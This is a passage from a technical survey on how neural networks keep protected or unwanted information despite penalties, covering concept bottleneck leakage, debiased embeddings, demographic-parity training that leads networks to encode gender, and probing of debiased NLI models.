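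The argument that the remedy works assumes a perfect discriminator and training that reaches the global optimum. Real and fake pairs then have the same distribution. The two cars in a real pair always have the same type, so the two cars in a fake pair must too. $N_c$ must therefore contain the car type, and the decoder must use it. No trained discriminator is perfect, so in practice the evidence for the remedy comes from the experiments. Even in the ideal case, $N_v$ can still encode the car type, as long as this never makes the decoder draw the wrong car.

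### A code that is independent of the car but depends on it to be read

Szabó and colleagues also found a failure that their discriminator cannot detect. Let the viewpoint $v$ be an angle between −180° and 180°, with every angle equally likely, and let the car type $c$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose the encoder stores

$$T(v,c) = v(2c-1)$$

in $N_v$. For cars of type 1 this is the angle itself, and for cars of type 0 it is the angle with its sign reversed. A car of type 1 at 30° gets the code 30, and a car of type 0 at 30° gets the code −30.

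The decoder can read the type from $N_c$ and undo the reversal, so it rebuilds every picture correctly. $N_v$ is also independent of the car type, because the code is spread evenly over the same range for both types, so an adversary of any capacity would predict the type from $N_v$ no better than chance. But if a user takes the viewpoint from a car of type 1 at 30° and applies it to a car of type 0, the decoder receives the code 30 and draws the car at −30° instead of 30°. The picture is realistic and shows the correct car, so the discriminator has no basis for rejecting it. Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity, because each car has its own frame of reference for the angle.

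The code resembles the XOR example, with the true viewpoint replacing the coin toss. The car is of type 1 if the code and the viewpoint have the same sign. According to Szabó and colleagues, the ambiguity can arise whenever at least two viewpoints are equally probable, even if the network trains on every possible picture. An encoder can swap those two viewpoints for some cars but not others without changing the distribution of the pictures.

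Training does not always produce such a code. Szabó and colleagues did not see it with handwritten digits or with cars on a white background. When they placed the same cars in front of varied photographs, most transfers were still correct, but some viewpoints came out wrong. They suggest that the greater complexity of the pictures may be the cause.

The same thing could happen in the smile classifier. Suppose half of the women and half of the men in the training photographs are smiling, and a penalised unit is 1 for smiling women and unsmiling men and 0 for everyone else. The unit is 1 for half of each group, so it is independent of gender. But a head that also receives gender from a free unit can compute whether each person is smiling, and changing the gender value in that free unit would reverse every prediction.

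### A coordinate reserved for gender

In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and four co-authors used a divided representation for word embeddings, this time with a place set aside for the protected attribute. Their method, GN-GloVe, modifies GloVe, a standard way of learning embeddings from text, to concentrate gender in the last coordinate of each word's vector. According to Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), the modified loss pushes male and female seed words apart in that coordinate. It also pushes the other coordinates of neutral words to be orthogonal to a gender direction, the average difference between female words and their male counterparts. Users can then drop the last coordinate and keep the rest.

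The penalty on the coordinates that users keep measures only one direction and leaves all the others free. An earlier method, which Tolga Bolukbasi and four co-authors published in 2016, has the same limit. It takes finished embeddings and sets each neutral word's component along the gender direction to zero.

Gonen and Goldberg tested both kinds of embedding for remaining gender information. They removed words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", and measured every other word's former bias, which is its component along the difference between "he" and "she" in the embeddings without debiasing. They then took the 5,000 words with the strongest former bias, half male-biased and half female-biased. They trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of these words and used it to predict the former bias of the other 4,000. They also sorted the 1,000 most biased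 words into two clusters without labels and checked whether the clusters matched the former bias. Finally, they correlated each word's former bias with the share of its nearest neighbours that were formerly biased towards one gender.

| Test | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts former bias | 98.65% | 96.53% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
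| Two clusters match former bias | 100% | 85.6% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.773 | 0.736 | 0.741 | 0.686 |

In an invented example with two coordinates, the first is the gender direction, and "nurse" is $(-2, 3)$, "receptionist" $(-1, 4)$ and "captain" $(2, -3)$. Projection sets the first coordinate to zero for all three words but leaves the second unchanged, so "nurse" remains close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". Gonen and Goldberg observe that most pairs of words keep their previous similarity after debiasing. A résumé classifier built on such embeddings could therefore still favour men through other stereotyped words, even though "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

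The accuracies apply to strongly stereotyped words, which are the easiest to classify. The 5,000 test words are about a tenth of the vocabulary for GN-GloVe and a fifth for the projected embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg do not state whether they dropped GN-GloVe's last coordinate, which the method reserves for gender, before the tests. If they kept it, part of the 96.53% accuracy may come from that coordinate, in which case the accuracy would be lower for users who drop it. The projected embeddings have no reserved coordinate, so this doubt does not affect their 88.88%.

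In the projected embeddings, the gender information stayed where it was. The projection is applied after training and computes each neutral word's new vector from its old one, so no training could have moved the information into other directions. GN-GloVe is trained from scratch with its penalty, so its training could have moved the information. Detecting this would require probing the free directions separately in GN-GloVe and in ordinary GloVe, but Gonen and Goldberg compare whole vectors. Their results fit a simpler explanation, that the associations were spread over many directions from the start and the penalty applied to only one of them.

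### Information inside the concept units

Concept bottleneck models control a representation by prescribing what its units must contain. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes one for recognising birds. A first network predicts from the photograph which concepts from a named list are present, such as red plumage or a pointed beak. A second network, the label predictor, receives only those predictions and names the species. A person can then explain the answer by pointing to the concepts.

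The concept units form a full cut, but other information can still pass through them. Researchers in this field use "leakage" for whatever the units encode beyond their concepts. A concept prediction is usually a soft score, a probability between 0 and 1, and the exact value can convey more than a yes or a no. Lockhart and colleagues demonstrate this with four groups of points in a plane, arranged so that knowing the concept is no help in predicting the label. If the concept score is simply the sigmoid of a point's vertical coordinate, the centres of the groups get these values:

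| Centre of group | Concept | Label | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, -2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| $(-1, 2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The soft score identifies all four groups and therefore the label, but once it is rounded to 0 or 1 to give the hard score, the label predictor can do no better than chance. In the experiment, a label predictor that copied the label of the nearest training points was right 86% of the time with soft scores and 50% with hard ones.

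Lockhart and colleagues describe an experiment by Anita Mahinpei and four co-authors in which a model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4". The experimenters removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so the correct concept values were always zero. The model should have been at chance, but it was right about 69% of the time.

The extra information in that result was a by-product of projecting an image onto a few numbers, rather than evidence of rerouting. The developers trained the concept network first, on concepts alone, so nothing rewarded it for encoding whether a digit was odd. The random layers that Alain and Bengio probed similarly preserved information about digits. When developers train both networks together, the label loss also reaches the concept units and rewards them for carrying more than their concepts.

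Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to predict its concept but not to encode only that concept. A unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. They add a penalty on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that unit $j$ has about the input beyond its concept. In practice, the penalty is the squared distance between the unit's value and a target that depends only on the concept, for example 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

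Leakage was estimated using factors that are relevant to the task but are not among the concepts. The measure was how much of the uncertainty about these factors the representation removes once the concepts are known. The MPI3D and Shapes3D datasets contain images of simple objects, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, CUB contains photographs of birds, and AwA2 contains photographs of other animals.

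| Data set | Leakage, ordinary concept model | Leakage, strictest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary concept model | Task accuracy, strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The task in MPI3D is to name an object's shape, and the concepts are other properties that predict the shape poorly. An ordinary concept model still named the shape correctly in 99.9% of cases, so the units assigned to those properties must have been carrying information about shape. Once the penalty removed this leakage, accuracy fell to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the drop as a defect, because the earlier accuracy depended on information the units were not supposed to have. On CIFAR-10 photographs,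 the penalty reduced leakage by only about one percentage point and accuracy by about three, and the researchers acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult for such varied data.

### Side channels around the concepts

A list of concepts seldom contains all the information a task needs, so many developers add a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that run from the input to the label predictor alongside the concepts. As in the car model, there is a controlled part (the concepts) and a free part (the side channel). The same danger also arises, because the label predictor can rely entirely on the side channel and make no use of the concepts.

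Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how far a model depends on its side channel. They run the model normally, and then again with the side channel set to a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer:

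$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}[y_x = \bar y_x]\big],$$

where $y_x$ is the normal answer and $\bar y_x$ the answer with the side channel disabled. If 600 of 1,000 test images keep their answer, the score is 60%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, the true score is then within about 4.3 points of this figure with 95% confidence. (Debot and Marra print an interval of two points, which is narrower than the inequality allows.)

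The score measures how much the model uses the side channel, whatever the channel encodes. But two runs can agree by chance. If each independently labelled 80% of faces "young", they would agree on 68% of them, so a score means little without the label frequencies.

Debot and Marra tested several designs on CelebA and on MNIST-Addition, a task in which the model adds two handwritten digits. Scores were low whenever they trained only for accuracy. The addition task is more informative because its concepts state which digits are in the picture and therefore determine the sum, so the label predictor needed nothing from the side channel. The models still relied on the side channel, even when the label predictor was a full neural network that could have learned to add. As with the swap loss, an objective that rewards only correct answers does not favour the controlled route over the free one.

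They then added a penalty on the divergence between the two runs' predictions. With this penalty, the models with capable label predictors reached high accuracy on the addition task without relying on the side channel. On CelebA, they compared the most accurate models that used a linear label predictor for the attribute "Young", trained with and without the penalty. Many of the largest weights belonged to unlabelled units when there was no penalty, but to concepts such as grey hair when there was one. Accuracy was almost the same, 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it.

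For some models, however, disabling the side channel removes part of the model's ability to compute the label, as well as information. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$ is present. No weighted sum of $c_1$ and $c_2$ can separate the two labels. But if one side unit is 1 when only $c_1$ is present, and another is 1 when only $c_2$ is present, adding the two gives the correct label. The side channel then adds no information to the concepts, but the answer depends on it completely. On the addition task, models with a linear label predictor were either very accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

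The example also shows why Debot and Marra do not rely on measures of information. One existing measure, the concept completeness score, compares predictions made from the concepts and the real side channel with predictions made from the concepts and a side channel guessed from them. The score would be high here because the side units can be guessed exactly. For a similar reason, Debot and Marra regard losses that force the side channel to differ from the concepts as neither sufficient, because the label predictor may still rely on side information unrelated to the concepts, nor necessary, because it may not use the side channel at all, whatever the channel holds.

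### Whether leakage should be removed

People who want to remove leakage worry mainly about its effect on explanations and corrections. If a unit named "red plumage" also encodes the shape of the beak, a person who sees its score cannot tell which information the label predictor uses. A user who knows the plumage is red can correct the unit by setting it to a standard high value and letting the model recompute the species, but this also deletes the extra information the label predictor had learned to use. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts at once could increase the error of ordinary concept models.

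Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. An animal classifier whose list lacks the concept "scales" will have trouble with reptiles unless it can get the missing information elsewhere. Formally, $I(Y; X \mid C)$, the information about the label that the input provides beyond the concepts, is greater than zero. A model without leakage cannot use this information, so its designer must accept either some leakage or lower accuracy.

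The defence covers only what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. Each concept's representation must divide into a part $\bar C_i$, which corrections overwrite, and a remainder $R_i$. Let $R$ be all the remainders, $\hat C_{-i}$ the representations of the other concepts and $C_{-i}$ their true values. The two conditions are

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

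The condition on the left requires the remainders to hold everything relevant to the label that the concepts lack. The condition on the right guards against copies of the concepts in the free units. If the free units also held a copy of "red plumage", the plumage unit would add no information to the other units, and the left side of that condition would be zero even if plumage matters for the species. A user could then overwrite the plumage unit without changing the answer.

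To encourage this division, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the label loss that the model incurs when all its concept units are overwritten with the true concepts:

$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big],$$

where $g$ produces the representations, $f$ is the label predictor and $L_y$ the label loss. Because the concepts are then always correct in the units that corrections overwrite, it is simpler for the network to use them there than to encode them a second time. A proof shows that minimising $L_{int}$ makes the remainders hold the missing information, but the proof assumes that the concepts already stay in their own part. For that, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the tendency of training to find simple solutions, a hypothesis with experimental support.

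One experiment used photographs of birds with a deliberately incomplete list of 22 concepts. A model with 500 free units beside the 22 concept units, trained with $L_{int}$, identified the species in 73.31% of cases, compared with 47.61% for a model with no free units and almost no leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections helped the model with free units more. Their label predictors also gave the most weight to much the same concepts. For an average species, the two models shared 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, while two training runs of the model without free units shared 4.45. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained the same architecture with free units but without $L_{int}$, the overlap fell to 2.01 and corrections stopped improving its accuracy, so the objective determined whether the label predictor used the concept units or bypassed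 them.

The better model would still do badly on Debot and Marra's score. The accuracies of two runs can differ by at most the share of images on which their answers differ. Assuming that the model's accuracy would be no higher than 47.61% with its free units disabled, disabling them must change its answer on at least 25.7% of the images, so its score can be no higher than 74.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga replies to this kind of objection that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage is less accurate and explains no more. The disagreement is partly about what a concept model is for. There is reason to keep the free units if the aim is accurate answers that respond to corrections, but not if someone needs to know everything that influenced an answer. Almudévar and colleagues themselves suggest, as future work, adding a unit for task-relevant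 information outside the concepts, which would keep that information out of the concept units.

The defence is weakest where the free units may carry information that the developers want to exclude. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model to learn shortcuts, which could harm fairness and privacy, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address it. The definition of benign leakage makes no exception for protected attributes. For example, if the concepts in a smile classifier do not fully determine who is smiling, gender may help to predict the label. The free units would then have to keep information about gender to meet the condition on the remainders.

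## Fairness penalties on the output and what the inner layers then encode

The demographic parity penalty measures only a network's output, so the inner layers can encode whatever helps bring the two groups' average scores together. Group membership is often the most helpful information for this.

### Why equal rates can require the group

In an invented example, a classifier gives each face a score and labels it as smiling if the score is above 0. The faces come from two equally large groups, A and B, whose scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and means of 0.5 and −0.5 respectively, so the classifier labels 69% of A and 31% of B as smiling. Subtracting 0.5 from A's scores and adding 0.5 to B's gives both groups a mean of 0 and a positive rate of 50%. The network can make this correction only if it has some signal that separates A from B.

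No single cut-off can replace the correction, because wherever the cut-off lies, a larger share of group A than of group B scores above it. To compare other rules, suppose the original scores were always right, so that exactly the people scoring above 0 are smiling.

| Rule with equal positive rates | Share of people it mislabels |
|---|---|
| Correct the scores by group | 19% |
| Label scores from 0 to 1.23, and scores below −1.23, as smiling | 28% |
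| Label nobody as smiling | 50% |

The middle row shows the best rule that uses only the score. It accepts the lowest scores and rejects the highest, which makes no sense as a way to judge smiles. The rule works by using the score as a rough substitute for the group, which is not an input. A very high score is evidence that someone belongs to A, and a very low score is evidence that they belong to B.

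No rule that gives both groups the same positive rate can do better than the group correction here. If that rate is $q$, the rule mislabels at least $|0.69 - q|$ of A and $|q - 0.31|$ of B. These add up to at least 0.38, or 19% of everyone. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this bound, $e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$, where $e$ is a group's error rate and $\pi$ its true share of positives.

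The correction also works better when the network detects people's group more accurately. If it identifies the group correctly for 90% of people, and its mistakes are unrelated to their scores, the same correction leaves a gap of 7 percentage points between the groups' positive rates. At 98%, the gap is 1.4 points. A larger correction could close the gap at 90%, but it would mislabel 23% of people instead of 19%. Training under a parity penalty can therefore reward more accurate detection of the group.

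Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove a general result behind the example. Among all rules that keep the gap in positive rates within a limit, the most accurate gives a positive answer when

$$P(y = 1 \mid x, z) \ge t_z,$$

with a separate threshold $t_z$ for each group $z$. To narrow the gap, a rule must accept more people from one group or fewer from the other. It loses least accuracy by accepting the likeliest positives among those it had rejected, and rejecting the least likely among those it had accepted.

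Many developers use the group during training but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton and his co-authors object that this changes little if the other features $x$ determine the group $z$. If $z = g(x)$, a model can compute any rule $f(x, z)$ as $f(x, g(x))$ without receiving $z$. If the features reveal the group only in part, the model relies on whatever correlates with it. In a simulation of hiring, women averaged 5 years' experience and men 11, and women had longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates favoured long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

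They found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections in the data. The features predicted gender only weakly, yet the parity constraint mostly benefited people whose applications resembled women's, and five women lost their places because of it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes how such a model can reach parity by favouring applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning.

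A later proof makes the dependence on the group explicit. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study predictions of a number, such as a salary, for two groups. They ask which function of $x$ alone has the smallest squared error while giving both groups the same distribution of predictions. Under mild assumptions, the best function depends on $x$ only through the ordinary prediction $\eta(x)$ and a second quantity,

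$$\Delta(x) \propto \frac{P(S=1 \mid X=x)}{p_1} - \frac{P(S=2 \mid X=x)}{p_2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the groups' shares of the population. $\Delta$ is in effect an estimate of which group the person belongs to. The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, which a network in training may not reach, and it does not determine where in a network the estimate would appear.

### Probing networks trained for equal rates

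The admissions models were logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers. Lohaus and colleagues looked for the same effect inside deep networks. They chose nine of CelebA's 40 labels and formed all 72 ordered pairs of a target, such as "Smiling", and a protected attribute, such as "Young". For each pair they trained a ResNet50 at 12 strengths of the parity penalty, from 0 to 30. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the 2,048 units of its last hidden layer.

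For each pair of labels, Kendall's rank correlation measures whether a stronger penalty goes with a more accurate probe, by comparing the networks two at a time. The correlation is 1 if the network with the stronger penalty has the more accurate probe in every comparison, 0.5 if it does in three of every four, and −1 if it never does. The analysis leaves out networks whose accuracy had fallen close to that of always giving the same answer, because a strong penalty can make a network give everyone nearly the same score.

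The correlation was positive for 71 of the 72 pairs, and statistically significant for 62 of those. The one negative correlation was far from significant ($p = 0.64$). If the penalty had no effect, about four of the 72 tests would be significant by chance. The tests are not independent, because they share photographs and labels, but this is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. When the target was "Attractive" and the protected attribute was "Male", the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8% and reached 98%.

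The probe was already right about nine times in ten without a penalty, so the penalty made an existing signal clearer. The layer may have held just as much information about gender before the penalty, with some of it in a form that a linear probe could not read. This difference in form matters little for the network's output, because the output head is a weighted sum and can use only linearly readable information.

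Lohaus and colleagues saw the rise again with a smaller network and with FairFace, another collection of photographs. It was less often significant when they penalised the absolute difference between the groups' averages instead of its square. It also appeared with "massaging", a method that adds no penalty but changes some training labels, from negative to positive in the disadvantaged group and from positive to negative in the other, until the positive rates are closer. Training for equal rates is therefore enough to produce the rise, whatever the penalty's formula and even without a penalty. Researchers have reported a similar rise after debiasing models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

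### A network with two heads

A probe shows that the last layer encodes gender, but the output might still ignore it. To find out, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network that uses gender openly and compared its decisions with those of the penalised networks. It has two heads on the same last layer $z(x)$. One head, $f$, predicts the target and the other, $g$, predicts the protected attribute $s$, coded as 0 or 1. Training minimises both errors together:

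$$\hat L(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L_{BCE}\big(\sigma(f(x_i)), y_i\big) + \big(g(x_i) - s_i\big)^2\Big],$$

where $L_{BCE}$ is the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. The squared error keeps $g$ close to 0 or 1. After training, they combine the heads into one score,

$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1 g(x) + a_2,$$

and search for the $a_1$ and $a_2$ that give the most accurate decisions within a chosen limit on the gap between groups. With $g = 1$ for group A, the correction in the invented example is $a_1 = -1$ and $a_2 = 0.5$.

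Both heads are weighted sums of the same units, $f = w_f \cdot z + b_f$ and $g = w_g \cdot z + b_g$, so they merge into a single head:

$$F(x) = (w_f + a_1 w_g)\cdot z(x) + (b_f + a_1 b_g + a_2).$$

Suppose one unit holds the original score and another holds the group. Then $w_f = (1, 0)$ and $w_g = (0, 1)$, and the merged head has weights $(1, -1)$ and constant 0.5. The merged network has the same architecture as an ordinary smile classifier, so its architecture no longer shows that it contains a gender classifier.

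The merged network was nearly as accurate as Lipton and colleagues' method, which needs each person's true gender to set its thresholds. On the "Attractive" task, with the gap reduced by at least 80%, the merged network was right in 77.0% of cases, compared with 77.2% for their method. It achieved that reduction on all eight tasks compared, while the ordinary penalty did so on only one.

To compare decisions, Lohaus and colleagues chose $a_1$ and $a_2$ so that $F$ imitated a given penalised network. For "Attractive", the two agreed about as often as two penalised networks trained from different random starting points. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of $g$ from the penalised network's score recovered the decisions of a network without any penalty. The match was slightly worse for the most strongly "massaged" networks, and for "Young", $F$ agreed with penalised ResNet50s less often than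 retrained networks agreed with each other.

They then used the imitation to estimate how many decisions depended on gender. For each person, they replaced $g(x)$ with the median value for the other gender and recomputed $F$. With the strongest usable penalty on "Attractive", this changed up to 30% of decisions, whereas retraining with a new random start changed only about 7%. In the invented example, the same replacement would change 34% of decisions, because the decision for everyone with an original score between −0.5 and 0.5 depends on the correction. For "Smiling", the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 points, and too few decisions changed for a clear conclusion.

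This test changes the imitation rather than the penalised network. Two networks can make the same decisions by different internal steps, so the agreement is indirect evidence that the penalised network uses gender. Removing the gender direction from the penalised network's last layer and recomputing the output would be a more direct test. Still, the probes show that the penalised network encodes gender where its head can use it, and its decisions shift as they would if the head used it.

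Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) later included the merged network in a software toolkit, *OxonFair*, and extended it to fairness measures other than demographic parity. Chris Russell is an author of both this work and the earlier one, so the toolkit is not an independent replication.

### Whether equal rates obtained this way are lawful

US anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, unjustified harm to a protected group from a seemingly neutral practice. A parity penalty is meant to reduce disparate impact. But a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. Some machine-learning researchers had claimed that a model cannot produce disparate treatment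 if it does not receive the protected attribute when it makes decisions.

Lohaus and colleagues argue against this claim. First, a decision can be disparate treatment even if the decision-maker only infers the group. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a case in which location served as a proxy for race, and add that a photograph reveals more than a location. Second, the two-headed network moves scores up or down by inferred gender, which amounts to using a different cut-off for each gender. Third, courts accept systematic differences in treatment as evidence, so they should judge a penalised network the same way if it makes the same decisions as the two-headed one.

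The conclusion applies only to some methods on some data, in areas such as employment, education and housing. Because retraining also changes decisions, nobody can prove that gender decided any one person's case. If the original scores came from labels known to be biased, a developer could also argue that two people with the same score were not in comparable situations. European law leaves more room to correct indirect discrimination.

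Legal opinion was already divided. Lipton and colleagues use the separate term "treatment disparity" for their technical criterion because its legal status is open to debate. Harned and Wallach, in *Stretching Human Laws* (2019), are more favourable to methods that use the group only in training. They compare these methods to auditing procedures that the law already accepts, and conclude that employers can reduce bias this way and still comply with Title VII. Joshua Kroll and six co-authors had likewise called it safest to build non-discrimination into the initial design of an algorithm. Lohaus and colleagues answer that this holds only as long as nobody knows how the trained system reaches its decisions. Jason Bent takes the opposite view and treats any fairness constraint that uses racial data as evidence of intent. Lohaus and colleagues reject this too, and would judge each system on its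 own facts.

Another legal argument, made in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), partly avoids the dispute. Equally accurate models can differ in their effects on groups, and the paper argues that a less discriminatory one almost always exists. A developer could then search many models for it instead of training one with a penalty. The search alone would not show how the chosen model reaches its smaller gap between groups.

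### Whether this is rerouting

Networks lower a parity penalty while their unpenalised units carry the attribute, as in rerouting, but the mechanism differs. In rerouting, the attribute reaches the output along a path that the penalty does not measure. A parity penalty measures the output itself, where every path ends, so when it falls, the gap between the groups' average scores has narrowed. Information about gender reaches the head and cancels a difference between the groups that would otherwise remain.

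A parity penalty has a gradient on the weights that carry the attribute, so the premise that it has none also fails. This gradient can strengthen those weights, because a clearer gender signal allows a more exact correction. The penalty itself can therefore lead the network to encode gender, whereas in the two-unit network the task loss led to the use of the free unit.

The comparison with unpenalised networks supports this account. Rerouting makes the attribute harder to recover from the penalised units and may make it easier to recover from the free ones. Lohaus and colleagues found it easier to recover from the last layer, which the loss did not require to be neutral. This is still a shortcut in the objective if the developers wanted a classifier that ignores gender, but not if they wanted only equal rates.

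A classifier that encodes gender is not necessarily unfair. Parikh and colleagues point out that the features needed for a task can also reveal a person's group, for instance when a disease is more common or causes different symptoms in one group. A probe on such features would predict the group even if the network made no other use of group membership.

### Penalties on the last layer, and the layers before it

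Lohaus and colleagues expect a different result from methods that penalise the last layer directly, such as an adversary on its units, but did not test them. With these methods, a probe on that layer should not become more accurate. The goal is also harder to meet, because any classifier built on the representation should be fair, and Lohaus and colleagues note that these methods usually reduce the classifier's accuracy more.

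Parikh and colleagues used five tabular datasets about people and two chest X-ray tasks. They widened the differences between groups by removing half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. They then trained ordinary models and models meant to have the same distribution of representations in both groups. The figures below come from the method that removed the most information, at its strongest setting. Probe and task scores are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

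| Data | Probe score, ordinary → penalised | Gap in positive rates | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| Dutch (census data) | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.98 → 0.64 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

The probes became less accurate, as Lohaus and colleagues had expected, though no method removed the information completely. A network with a small gap between groups at the output can therefore have a last layer that encodes the group more clearly than before, or much less clearly. Accuracy on the prediction task fell sharply for the tabular data but hardly at all for the X-rays. On the Dutch data, equalising the groups' positive rates also widened the gap between their error rates from 0.05 to 0.31.

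A neutral last layer does not show that the network ignored the group. In the invented example, an earlier layer could hold the original score $f$ and the group $g$, and pass on only $f - g + 0.5$. This corrected score has the same distribution in A and B, so no adversary, however strong, could predict the group from it better than chance. But the decisions would be the same as those of the two-headed network, and switching people's values of $g$ would change just as many decisions. The data processing inequality limits what the output reveals about the group, but does not stop earlier layers from using the group to compute that output.

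Parikh and colleagues point out that if a disease looks different in two groups, a model can give both groups the same distribution of representations only by treating similar patients from different groups differently. They probed only the penalised representation, so their results do not show whether this happened in earlier layers. Lohaus and colleagues leave that question to future work. Answering it would require probing each earlier layer in networks with and without the penalty, and testing whether changing the group signal there changes the decisions.

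## Training models to ignore spurious features

Developers face a similar problem when they want a model to ignore spurious features and stay accurate on new data. They penalise reliance on such a feature, then test the model on examples where following it gives the wrong answer. A model can pass this test while still encoding the feature, or fail it despite satisfying the penalty. The result depends partly on whether the penalty applies to the output, the input, the units in between or the differences between sources of data.

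### A weak model that learns the cue

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a collection of about 430,000 such pairs, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is more likely to follow from it, so a model can use word overlap as a cue. The cue is misleading when the premise is "The dog chased the cat" and the hypothesis is "The cat chased the dog". The HANS test set contains only pairs with complete overlap, and its counter-examples are the pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow.

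*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studies methods that discourage this rule by training two models. A weak model is meant to learn little besides the cue, because it receives only measures of overlap, is very small or has few training examples. Its predictions then alter the loss of the main model, here the language model BERT.

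One way to combine the two is a product of experts. Training multiplies the probabilities $p_b$ from the weak model and $p_m$ from the main model, and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_b + \log p_m).$$

Suppose there are only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow", and the weak model gives "follows" a probability of 0.9 whenever the words overlap. If the main model is undecided at 0.5, the normalised product is 0.9. For an overlapping pair that does follow, the error is then 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the main model alone, so learning the overlap cue would reduce the error only slightly. For a counter-example, the error is 0.9, so training pushes the main model strongly towards learning what distinguishes it.

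Debiased focal loss instead multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. Examples that can be solved using the cue therefore contribute little to the loss. A third method, confidence regularisation, makes a teacher model's predictions less confident on those examples and trains a new model to imitate the adjusted predictions. All three methods change which outputs training rewards, without measuring any hidden units.

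### How many bits a probe saves

Mendelson and Belinkov froze the trained models, then trained linear probes to detect overlap from BERT's summary of the two sentences, the same numbers that the output head receives. Two probes can reach the same accuracy even when one needed far more examples, so Mendelson and Belinkov also used description length, a measure that Voita and Titov introduced in 2020.

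Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, while only the sender knows which pairs overlap. In a balanced set, each answer costs one bit to transmit. After the first batch, both sides train the same probe on the answers sent so far. An answer to which the probe gives probability $p$ then costs only $-\log_2 p$ bits, for example 0.15 bits at $p = 0.9$. They retrain the probe after every batch. If the representation presents the cue clearly, the probe learns it early and the later batches are cheap. The compression is the ratio of the two totals,

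$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}.$$

For 10,000 pairs, a compression of 3.2 means 3,125 bits instead of 10,000, and a compression of 4.9 means 2,041.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on HANS counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| BERT before training on MNLI | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
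| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
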